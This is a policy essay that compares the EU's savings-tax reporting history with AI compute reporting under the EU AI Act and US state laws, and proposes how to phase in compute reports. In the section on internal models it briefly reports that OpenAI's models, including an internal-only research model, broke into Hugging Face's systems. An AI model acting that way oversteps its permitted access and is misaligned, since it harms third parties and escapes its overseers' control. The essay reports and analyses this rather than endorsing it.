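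If the man in Cologne exchanged his Strasbourg deposit for shares, Germany would now receive data on the dividends and the value of the account, so it could see that he had not spent the €200,000. If the woman in Lyon put her Zurich account in a Panamanian company that only held investments, the Swiss bank would have to identify her and report her to France. Moving the money to a bank in another country would help her only if that country did not send data to France. Hakelberg (2016), in *Power in International Tax Policy*, counts more than 100 countries that had agreed to automatic exchange since 2014, including all the major offshore centres. The United States did not join and relied on its own FATCA agreements.

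The Council justified the wider scope by citing the kinds of avoidance that had undermined the Savings Directive. It wanted to stop taxpayers from escaping by moving money to institutions or products outside the rules. It asked for balances because the capital itself might be income on which the owner had never paid tax. It generally set no minimum amounts, since a saver could stay below them by splitting an account between several banks.

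The new rules still had exceptions. According to FM magazine's *OECD issues standard for global automatic exchange of financial information*, the look-through applies only to passive entities, broadly those whose income comes mainly from investments, so the owners of a company that runs an active business can go unreported. The repeal also reopened a few small gaps. Under the Savings Directive an individual broker could be a paying agent, but the CRS rules apply only to institutions. The revised directive would also have looked through some tax-exempt trading entities, which the CRS does not. The Commission considered these cases marginal and thought covering them would cost far more than it was worth.

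### Whether the narrow start helped

OECD documents give some support to both sides of the argument over what the Savings Directive contributed. In one document, the OECD calls the directive the first multinational programme of automatic exchange. Another, the *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters*, states that the CRS "incorporates progress made within the European Union", but names FATCA as the catalyst.

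The narrow start gave tax authorities formats and routines for the wider system, as its defenders argue, but it helped banks less. Directive 2014/107/EU required the new data format to be based on the one used for savings data, and it kept the same secure network between tax authorities. By 2016 these authorities had been exchanging bulk data for a decade. The Commission reported that banks were already building or adapting computer systems for FATCA, and that the CRS took its principles for identifying customers from FATCA.

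The 94 jurisdictions that had committed to the CRS planned to begin exchanging data in 2017 or 2018, although more than half had never taken part in the Savings Directive. If those plans were realistic, this suggests that years of practice with savings data brought the start forward by a year at most, though the practice may also have produced better data. Austria, which had withheld tax instead of reporting, was the only member state that needed the extra year. Luxembourg started on time after a single year of reporting under the Savings Directive.

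The directive also produced evidence about where savers would move their money. By November 2008, more than a year before FATCA, the Commission had described their use of companies, funds, insurance and structured products. It had not, however, proposed to collect data on dividends or account balances, and FATCA collected both. Experience with the directive showed European governments why they needed wider rules, but the American law gave them a model wider than anything the Commission had thought it could get through the Council.

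Critics answer that the narrow start gave secrecy states revenue and a lawful alternative to reporting, and that outside pressure widened the rules. The record from 2008 to 2013 mostly supports them. The review worked as planned and the Commission proposed amendments, but two governments with an interest in the old arrangement blocked them. Switzerland's 2012 agreements show that the withholding tax, a step towards automatic exchange, had also become a model for avoiding it. Belgium is the exception, because it gave up the tax before FATCA existed.

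The vetoes deprived home countries of four years of reports on the companies, policies and structured products that the repairs covered. Under the timetable in the 2008 proposal, a law that entered into force in 2009 would have applied from January 2012, whereas the CRS applied from January 2016. The loss was probably largest for accounts in the reporting states, because Luxembourg and Austria would still have withheld tax instead of reporting, and Switzerland would have needed a new agreement before its banks had to apply the look-through rules.

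The withholding tax is not the only reason for the narrow scope either. Reporting states such as Germany and Britain could have pressed in 2008 for the directive to cover dividends, and most governments did not want it to.

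## What AI compute reporting covers today

Among today's main AI laws, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to tell a public authority how much compute it uses to train a model. California uses compute only to decide which developers its law covers, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, no government automatically exchanges compute reports with another.

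### Notifying the European Commission

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. If a model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, the act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. Its provider must then notify the European Commission. The provider is normally the company that develops the model, or has another firm develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name.

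The provider must notify within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve chips well before training starts, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) they should estimate the total in advance and notify the Commission then. One accepted method is

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

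where peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Using the guidelines' own figures for this chip, 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, it passes the threshold after about 23 days.

In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached it. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30 per cent, so a provider that expects to use 8 × 10^24 operations could use slightly more than 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate. It must still track its compute during training and notify if it sees that it will pass the threshold.

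The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the requests as less simple than their title suggested.

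Unlike the Savings Directive's reports, these are written by the developer about itself. The French tax office could compare the Lyon saver's return with a bank's report, but the Commission receives no second report from the cloud company that rented out the chips. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three policy groups raised this problem and called for the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute. The AI Office can already demand documents, but as with exchange on request, that power is most useful once the office has a reason to ask.

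The threshold is also becoming outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. A fixed number of operations catches more models as computing becomes cheaper, including many that are no longer among the most capable, whereas savers could avoid a fund rule by staying under its limit.

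### The American state laws

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Training one on the same 10,000 chips would take almost eight months. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later training as well as the original run.

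Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do not have to tell the office how many computing operations they used.

New York's RAISE Act originally also had a cost test, which limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Lawmakers replaced this test with California's definitions (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Unlike California's law, it requires developers to state their identity and, if they are privately or closely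 held, their ownership (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). Illinois used the same compute and revenue thresholds in the law it passed in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Training threshold | What the authority receives | Authority | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Compute estimate and method; serious incidents | European Commission | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
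| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Company identity and ownership; safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Internal-use reports; safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | January 2027 (audits from 2028) |

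In New York and Illinois, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. New York's reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A state official could not learn from SB 53 reports how much compute a developer had used, or where. There is still a reasonable case for asking about risks and incidents instead of operations, because an operation count is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about risks that later policies can use.

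### Federal rules, China and exchange between governments

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement broader than any of these laws. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

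In January 2024 the department had also proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers, and report those that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. This was the closest American equivalent to the paying agent, because the business selling the compute would have reported its customer. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order, and the proposal appears never to have taken effect.

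Congress has not replaced these rules. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members proposed in July 2026, would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under one national standard (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The state laws also face opposition from the president. In December 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

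China's main filing duty for generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to companies that offer the public a service that could influence public opinion, regardless of how much compute they use. These companies must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The rules leave out models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

None of these laws requires the authority to send the reports it receives to other countries at fixed intervals. This matters little inside the EU, because the Commission receives every notification itself. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports. That would only spare developers from reporting twice. The EU is seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report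 that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms will make American participation more likely.

### Which activities count

Savers escaped the directive by changing which product they held, who owned it or where it was held. Developers could look for similar gaps in compute reporting, but a gap in a law's wording does not show that anyone has used it. Johannesen could observe deposits leaving Swiss banks when the withholding tax began, but there are no comparable public figures on compute, and the laws are too new for much of a pattern to have emerged.

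The largest omission is the compute that companies use to run models, because all four thresholds count only training. If the developer with 10,000 chips finished training after 23 days and then ran its model on the same chips for a year at the same utilisation, it would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly sixteen times the training total. It would not have to report any of those operations.

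A report on training can leave out most of what a company does with its chips, because it doesn't cover running models. Companies run models mainly to serve customers or do their own work, so running them isn't a sign of avoidance.

The EU counts the compute used to run a model in one case, when a developer uses the model to generate training data for a new model and keeps that data private. The developer must add those operations to the new model's total, including the operations used to generate data it throws away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations for all 100.

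#### Later training

Developers now do much of their work after the first large training run, by fine-tuning a model on specialised data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. Both the EU and California count the compute used for this toward their thresholds. Under the EU guidelines, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

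The EU rule is looser when a different company does the later training. That company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 1.5 × 10^25. This exceeds the 10^25 threshold by itself but is only a quarter of the original, so the second company would normally not have to notify anyone. If it did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25 and it would have to notify, just as banks that lacked information about a fund had to report more.

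The one-third rule is only a guide, and the Commission can still treat the second company as a provider if that company has significantly changed the model's abilities. The Commission also already knows about the original model if that model's provider has sent a notification. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications were large enough to meet the test.

The EU's transitional rule leaves another gap, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The extension covers the model's whole life. On that wording, a company could keep training an older model for two years without notifying the Commission. The exemption for older bonds left a similar gap in savings reporting, but bonds keep paying interest until they mature, whereas developers replace their models quickly.

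#### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a developer has a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The developer uses 10^24 operations to generate training data with that model and 3 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on the data. The smaller model's total is 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although it may have learned much of what the larger one can do.

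The Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it first has to find out about it. The gap matters most if the larger model was never on the EU market, because the Commission may then not have been notified of either model. The number of distilled models on the market would not show how many developers were avoiding the threshold, because developers also distil to get models that are cheaper to run.

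#### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act's definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exclusion could exempt internal testing from the law.

The Commission's own documents suggest that the AI Act covers some unreleased models. A company that plans to release a model should notify the Commission before training it, and therefore before testing it internally. The guidelines also treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume unreleased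 models are exempt. The hardest case is a model that a company uses only for research and never means to release. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

That case mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

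The incident is a strong argument for telling authorities about internal models as well as released ones, although a compute report alone would not have prevented the break-in. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the model internal to avoid notifying the Commission. California's law is better suited to internal models because the risk summaries that large developers send to the state are specifically about internal use.

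### Whose compute it is

A developer cannot avoid the EU's duty by having a subsidiary rent the chips, because the duty falls on whoever offers the model. A developer that has another firm train a model and then sells the model under its own name is still the provider. It also cannot avoid the duty by having two subsidiaries each train a model below the threshold and then combining the models, because the guidelines require a provider that merges models to add up the compute that went into each.

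Current reporting is weak at detecting compute that developers leave out. A developer could rent chips from several cloud companies through several subsidiaries, and none of those companies would have to tell the Commission what the subsidiary was training or who owned it. Renting this way is lawful, and a developer may do it for reasons unrelated to reporting. But if the developer left some of that compute out of its estimate, the Commission would have no outside figure to check the estimate against. New York's ownership statements will name the people behind some developers, but they do not cover the firms that rent compute on a developer's behalf.

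The revenue test in the state laws is a more obvious gap. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large developer cannot get under the limit by training its models in a small subsidiary, but an independent start-up can still fall below it. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $112 million, which investors could supply before the company had sold anything. The start-up would still have to report safety incidents, but it would not have to send California any assessment of the risks from using its model internally.

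### Where the model is trained and sold

The AI Act applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, even if the company and all its chips are elsewhere, and providers from outside the EU must appoint an EU representative. Moving a data centre to Singapore would therefore not take a model outside the act, whereas the Savings Directive stopped covering a deposit once it was moved there. New York's law similarly covers models that developers build, deploy or operate in the state.

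A developer can stay outside the EU rules by keeping its model off the EU market and clearly excluding the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the provider. These rules help protect EU customers, but they give officials less information about models kept off the EU market. A developer that trains a model in a country without reporting rules and uses it only there does not have to tell the Commission or any American state, however much compute it uses.

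Rules on data centres could reveal such activity, but only in places that adopt them, and existing rules serve other purposes. Since 2024, EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use, but not what their customers train. A US bill by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects every year (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026)).

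That limit would be too high to reveal all large training runs, even if the reports covered compute. A 50-megawatt site can power about 36,000 H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At 50 per cent utilisation, a training run on those chips could pass the EU's threshold in less than a week and the American states' threshold in just over two months.

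## Choosing the order in which to phase in compute reporting

A government that introduces compute reporting in stages must decide what companies report, who files the reports and whose compute use to add together. It must also decide which countries to wait for, what to accept instead from countries that refuse, what to exempt at first and when to widen the rules. EU ministers faced the same decisions about savings. Their definition of interest and their terms for the states that withheld tax instead of reporting were especially hard to change later.

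### What to count

A compute report can cover training alone, everything a company does with its chips, or the chips themselves. The AI laws in the EU and the three American states count training compute. The Savings Directive was similarly narrow, and tax offices stopped receiving reports on savers who switched to products it didn't cover.

This experience favours requiring companies to report more than their training compute from the start. If a company's training total falls, an authority that receives only that figure cannot tell whether the company is now using the chips to run models, has rented them out or has switched them off.

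The argument is weaker for compute than for savings, because a structured product could do nearly the same job as a deposit, whereas running a model is usually no substitute for training one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses an exception called inference scaling, in which a model performs better by using more operations on each task. Someone could misuse a model this way without training anything, but according to the paper, it is uncertain whether this would take enough compute for a cloud company to notice. Total operations are therefore a poor way to detect misuse, though they are a useful check on training figures.

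The chips are the nearest thing to an account balance. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that rules on models come with a duty to register clusters, or groups of linked chips, above a set computing speed or amount of memory. With such a register, an authority could adapt the test that the European Commission ran on bank deposits:

coverage = operations reported ÷ operations the registered chips could have performed

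A cluster of 36,000 H100 chips at 50 per cent utilisation can perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations in six months. If the reports for that cluster add up to 7 × 10^25 operations, they cover 25 per cent of that total, and the authority has a reason to ask about the rest. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as idle chips or hundreds of small customers.

The definitions also need a rule for doubtful cases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the act's duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A compute law could follow the Savings Directive's approach to funds with unknown holdings and treat operations as training whenever a company cannot show what they were for.

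### Who reports

The cloud company is the closest equivalent to the paying agent, because it deals directly with the user and bills for the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how many operations each customer ran, using the kind of formula in the EU's guidelines, and check the result against the chip-hours they billed. They would send the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, or to accredited auditors. A regulator could then compare a developer's estimate with a figure from another business, which the European Commission cannot do today.

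The extra work should be modest, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that cloud companies' systems already record the main indicators a regulator would need. But it also notes that these records leave out compute that companies run on their own premises.

That is a large omission. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of them also develop leading models. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, no separate business sells it the compute, so a report from Google is a self-declaration.

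Governments therefore need cloud companies to report on their customers and owners to report their own use. The cluster register would help to check the owners' reports, but the owners would also supply the information in the register. Sales records from chip makers could confirm how many chips an owner had bought. Rahman includes chip tracking and forensic accounting among the possible safeguards.

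### Whose use to add together

Suppose cloud companies must report every customer that uses more than 10^26 operations, and a developer building a model with 2.4 × 10^26 operations divides the work equally among three of them. Each company supplies 8 × 10^25 operations and correctly reports nothing, so the authority does not learn of a project that uses more than twice the reporting threshold.

Matching customer names would not help if the developer rented compute from each company through a different subsidiary. The authority would see the total only if someone added up compute use by ultimate owner. The Savings Directive did not look through to the owner in this way when a Panamanian company held a Swiss account.

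Adding up compute by owner would still fail if the law applied the limit to each stage of the work separately. The table divides the developer's total by stage and cloud company, in units of 10^25 operations, so the limit of 10^26 operations appears as 10.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
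| Generating training data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All stages | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Only the overall total of 24 is above the limit. If the law combines the cloud companies but counts each stage separately, the largest figure is 9. If it combines the stages but counts each company separately, the largest is 8. A count that restarts with every half-yearly report would also let the developer stay under the limit, by spreading the work over time.

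*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this kind of division "compute structuring". It says the practice will be difficult to detect unless cloud companies share information, but that it is unclear how likely developers are to try it. A developer may also use three suppliers for ordinary reasons, perhaps because no single one has enough free chips, and the authority needs the total in either case.

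*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform on which cloud companies would share information with each other. But some of these companies also build models, and they would learn how much compute their competitors were renting. It would be safer for each company to report separately to an authority that adds up the figures.

For that to work, the reporting threshold has to be far below the threshold for any heavier duty. If cloud companies reported every customer above 10^25 operations, all three would have reported this developer, and it would have needed at least 24 suppliers to avoid every report. At the earlier assumption of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations on H100 chips cost about $11 million, so few small businesses would appear in the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar idea from the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim,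 in which cloud companies would track chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at customers' data or code.

An authority could track the few leading developers by keeping a list of their subsidiaries. Look-through matters most for a developer the authority has never heard of, where the cloud company has to find out who owns the customer. The review includes such ownership checks among the identity checks it describes for cloud customers. Governments should require ownership checks before the first reports fall due, give each owner one identification number, and set a date by which the checks must cover existing customers, which the Savings Directive never did for older bank customers.

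### Which countries to wait for

Willing countries could start compute reporting on a fixed date and let others join later. The EU instead waited for 15 jurisdictions outside its borders before applying the Savings Directive, because ministers feared that savers would move their deposits there.

A developer can also move quickly by renting chips in another country, but only if someone there has enough to spare, and a large data centre takes much longer to build than a bank account takes to open. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the five companies in Epoch AI's estimate, all of them American, so a US law could in principle reach it without waiting for another government. Other countries might object to American reporting rules for data centres on their territory, and the law would miss most of what Chinese companies own. But making the start date depend on China would give its government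 the kind of veto that Luxembourg had.

American companies could fairly complain if they alone had to delay training or pay for audits. They would have much less reason to complain about a half-yearly report based on billing records. Governments could therefore start the reports on a fixed date and make only the training delays and audits depend on what other countries do.

### What a refusing state could do instead

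Withholding could substitute for reporting because tax offices wanted money as well as names, and a bank could hand over the money without the names. If governments instead charged for unreported compute, regulators still would not know who was building a powerful model or what precautions they were taking. The closest substitutes for compute reporting are inspection and a cap on compute use.

Under a cap, a state that kept cloud customers' names secret would limit each customer to, say, 10^25 operations a year. Other governments would then know that nobody was training a very large model there. To enforce the cap, the state would have to add up each owner's use across all its cloud companies, or the developer in the example could avoid it by using more suppliers. A state that added up this use properly would already have nearly all the information that belongs in a report. Other governments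 would also need a way to check that the state was enforcing the cap, and a developer could still divide its work among several such states.

Inspectors could make those checks by examining records at the data centre, without taking away the customers' names. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect cloud companies' identity records, usage logs and system settings, though it proposes this in addition to reporting. If inspectors picked a tenth of a state's data centres at random every six months, the chance of visiting a particular one at least once in three years would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 per cent. If they could visit only data centres they already suspected, they would have the same difficulty as a tax office that relies on exchange on request.

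Either substitute for reporting, a cap or inspection, could encourage a state to keep refusing to report, but inspection is more likely to. Under a cap, the state would lose its largest customers, which would give it a reason to switch to reporting. Under inspection, it could keep them and perhaps attract others who valued secrecy. Luxembourg could likewise keep customers who valued secrecy under the Savings Directive, and it also kept a quarter of the tax it withheld. A substitute for compute reporting should therefore bring the refusing state no revenue, and should expire on a set date unless every reporting state agrees to extend it.

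Governments could also put pressure on states that refuse to report, as the United States did with FATCA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal under which developers would need a licence to train above a set amount of compute, and cloud companies could refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Reporting countries could apply the same restriction to companies from states that do not report.

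Controlling access to chips would apply stronger pressure. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ones Amodei supports for this purpose.

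These measures are meant to keep compute from China, not to make China report the compute it has. They could encourage reporting only if the United States were willing to sell chips to states that complied. A state that has no chance of buying those chips gains nothing by reporting and has more reason to make its own, which foreign governments would find harder to count.

### What to exempt at first

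The Savings Directive's exemption for older bonds was wider than its purpose required, and governments could make the same mistake with small AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that many of the regulations Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. The cost of risk assessments and audits is a good reason to spare small companies those duties, but not to leave them out of a report that their cloud company files.

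David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to low thresholds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he criticised a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, for treating every model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He thinks the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, and he is probably right if the threshold stays fixed. Covering them is a serious problem if passing the threshold brings audits, but a small one if it adds two lines to a cloud company's report.

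### When to widen the rules

The European Commission reviewed the Savings Directive every three years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over three years, that is

2.5³ ≈ 16

A developer that can perform 10^25 operations today with its share of new chips could perform 1.6 × 10^26 three years later with the same share, passing the American states' threshold without gaining on its competitors. Gaps in a law's definitions would grow too. If the law excludes the compute used to run models, and that compute stays a constant share of the total, the excluded amount also becomes 16 times larger between reviews.

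This estimate assumes that a recent trend continues. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If growth were 1.5-fold a year, the three-year increase would be only 3.4-fold. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the increase over three years would be 125-fold.

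Passing new rules also takes time. If quarterly chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would grow about 130-fold in the five years and four months the Council took to adopt the 2008 amendments. A compute law that waits three years for a review and then needs a new political agreement would be out of date for most of the time it was in force.

The directive's fund threshold, which tightened on a date already set in the law, is a better model. A compute law could start with training and add all other operations a year later unless lawmakers voted against the expansion. But lawmakers who fix a schedule in advance have to guess where the gaps will appear. Lowering the fund threshold, for example, did not bring life insurance into the directive. Regulators would therefore also need the power to add new kinds of use to the reports between reviews, within limits set by law.

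In the United States, the states could widen some of the reporting requirements themselves. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Under such a law, California could require reports on the compute used to run models without waiting for Congress to act. But if every state chose its own definitions, companies could end up as confused as the banks that had to decide which foreign partnerships counted as taxed.

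### Three possible sequences

The EU began its savings rules with a narrow scope and many countries. The closest recent proposal for compute is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Under it, governments or an international body would require large cloud companies to identify customers above set thresholds. The companies would also have to refuse large amounts of compute to unverified users, which goes beyond reporting. Wide membership leaves developers fewer places to go to avoid the rules, but it could take years to negotiate. The developer in the example would also go unnoticed in every participating country unless somebody added up its use.

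Another approach is to begin with broad rules in a few countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes closest to this with an outline for legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside companies
- speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement
- control over the pace of progress at the frontier

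He intends these principles for American states and other countries as well as Congress, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

None of the five is a duty to report compute. The closest is the requirement for a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally. Evaluators with employee-level access could presumably also see how much compute a project was using. Parekh writes that in September Amodei suggested limiting the compute that companies use for research into more capable models. By November, Amodei preferred to block models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

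Compute reports would still be useful under that plan. Parekh notes that the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and a regulator has to know which companies those are. Without reports from cloud companies, the regulator would depend on developers to identify themselves.

Governments could instead start by collecting broad data and imposing only light duties. The half-yearly reports proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and Rahman's cluster register would together provide most of the data, although neither paper presents its proposal as the first stage of a wider system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) supports the general idea of putting prerequisites first, criticising OpenAI's proposed framework for AI rules as a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

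The experience of the Savings Directive favours starting with broad data and light duties in the few countries whose companies own most of the chips. Broad data would at least let a regulator see compute move between uses or owners, which tax offices could not do with savings. The main drawback is that reports alone do not make any model safer, and companies could cite them as a reason to delay stronger rules. Governments may also find it hard to agree on broad data. If they can accept only a narrow start, they should put the later stages and their dates in the same law.

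### Where the comparison with savings fails

Automatic exchange was designed for millions of savers, too many for tax offices to question one by one. Leading AI developers are few enough for a regulator to know by name, so requests for information should work better for compute than they did for savings. But a tax office can do its job well while overlooking 1 per cent of accounts, whereas overlooking even one AI developer matters far more because that developer may have the most dangerous model.

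Large data centres are also much easier to find than bank accounts. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing power of the largest sites and names their owners and users. For example, it lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Outsiders can therefore check whether a register is missing a very large site. They cannot see what the chips are doing, and smaller sites are harder to spot.

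Compute reports are more sensitive than savings reports. Hardly anyone except the tax office could use the figure for the Lyon saver's interest, but a competitor could use a developer's monthly compute to estimate when the developer's next model was likely to appear. This is a reason to collect few details, restrict who can read them and send other countries rounded totals. But some savings reports were too vague to use, and compute reports would have the same problem if too much detail were removed.

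France and Luxembourg disagreed about tax revenue, but neither considered the other a military threat. The United States and China may treat figures on each other's compute as intelligence, and each has reason to doubt the figures it receives from the other. Automatic exchange is therefore more likely to begin among allies. Rivals may have to start with inspections that both sides can check, despite the risk that these permanently replace reports.

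Late information is also much less useful for compute than for tax. France can often still collect back taxes and penalties on a hidden account it discovers after ten years, but a regulator that learns a model has already helped someone attack a hospital's computers can fine the developer without being able to undo the attack. On 100,000 H100 chips at 50 per cent utilisation, the developer in the example would need about 56 days for its 2.4 × 10^26 operations. If it started on 1 January, it would finish in late February, but the cloud companies' reports for that half-year would arrive in July at the earliest. Regulators can use half-yearly reports to check whether developers are telling the truth, but for the largest projects they also need notice before training begins.
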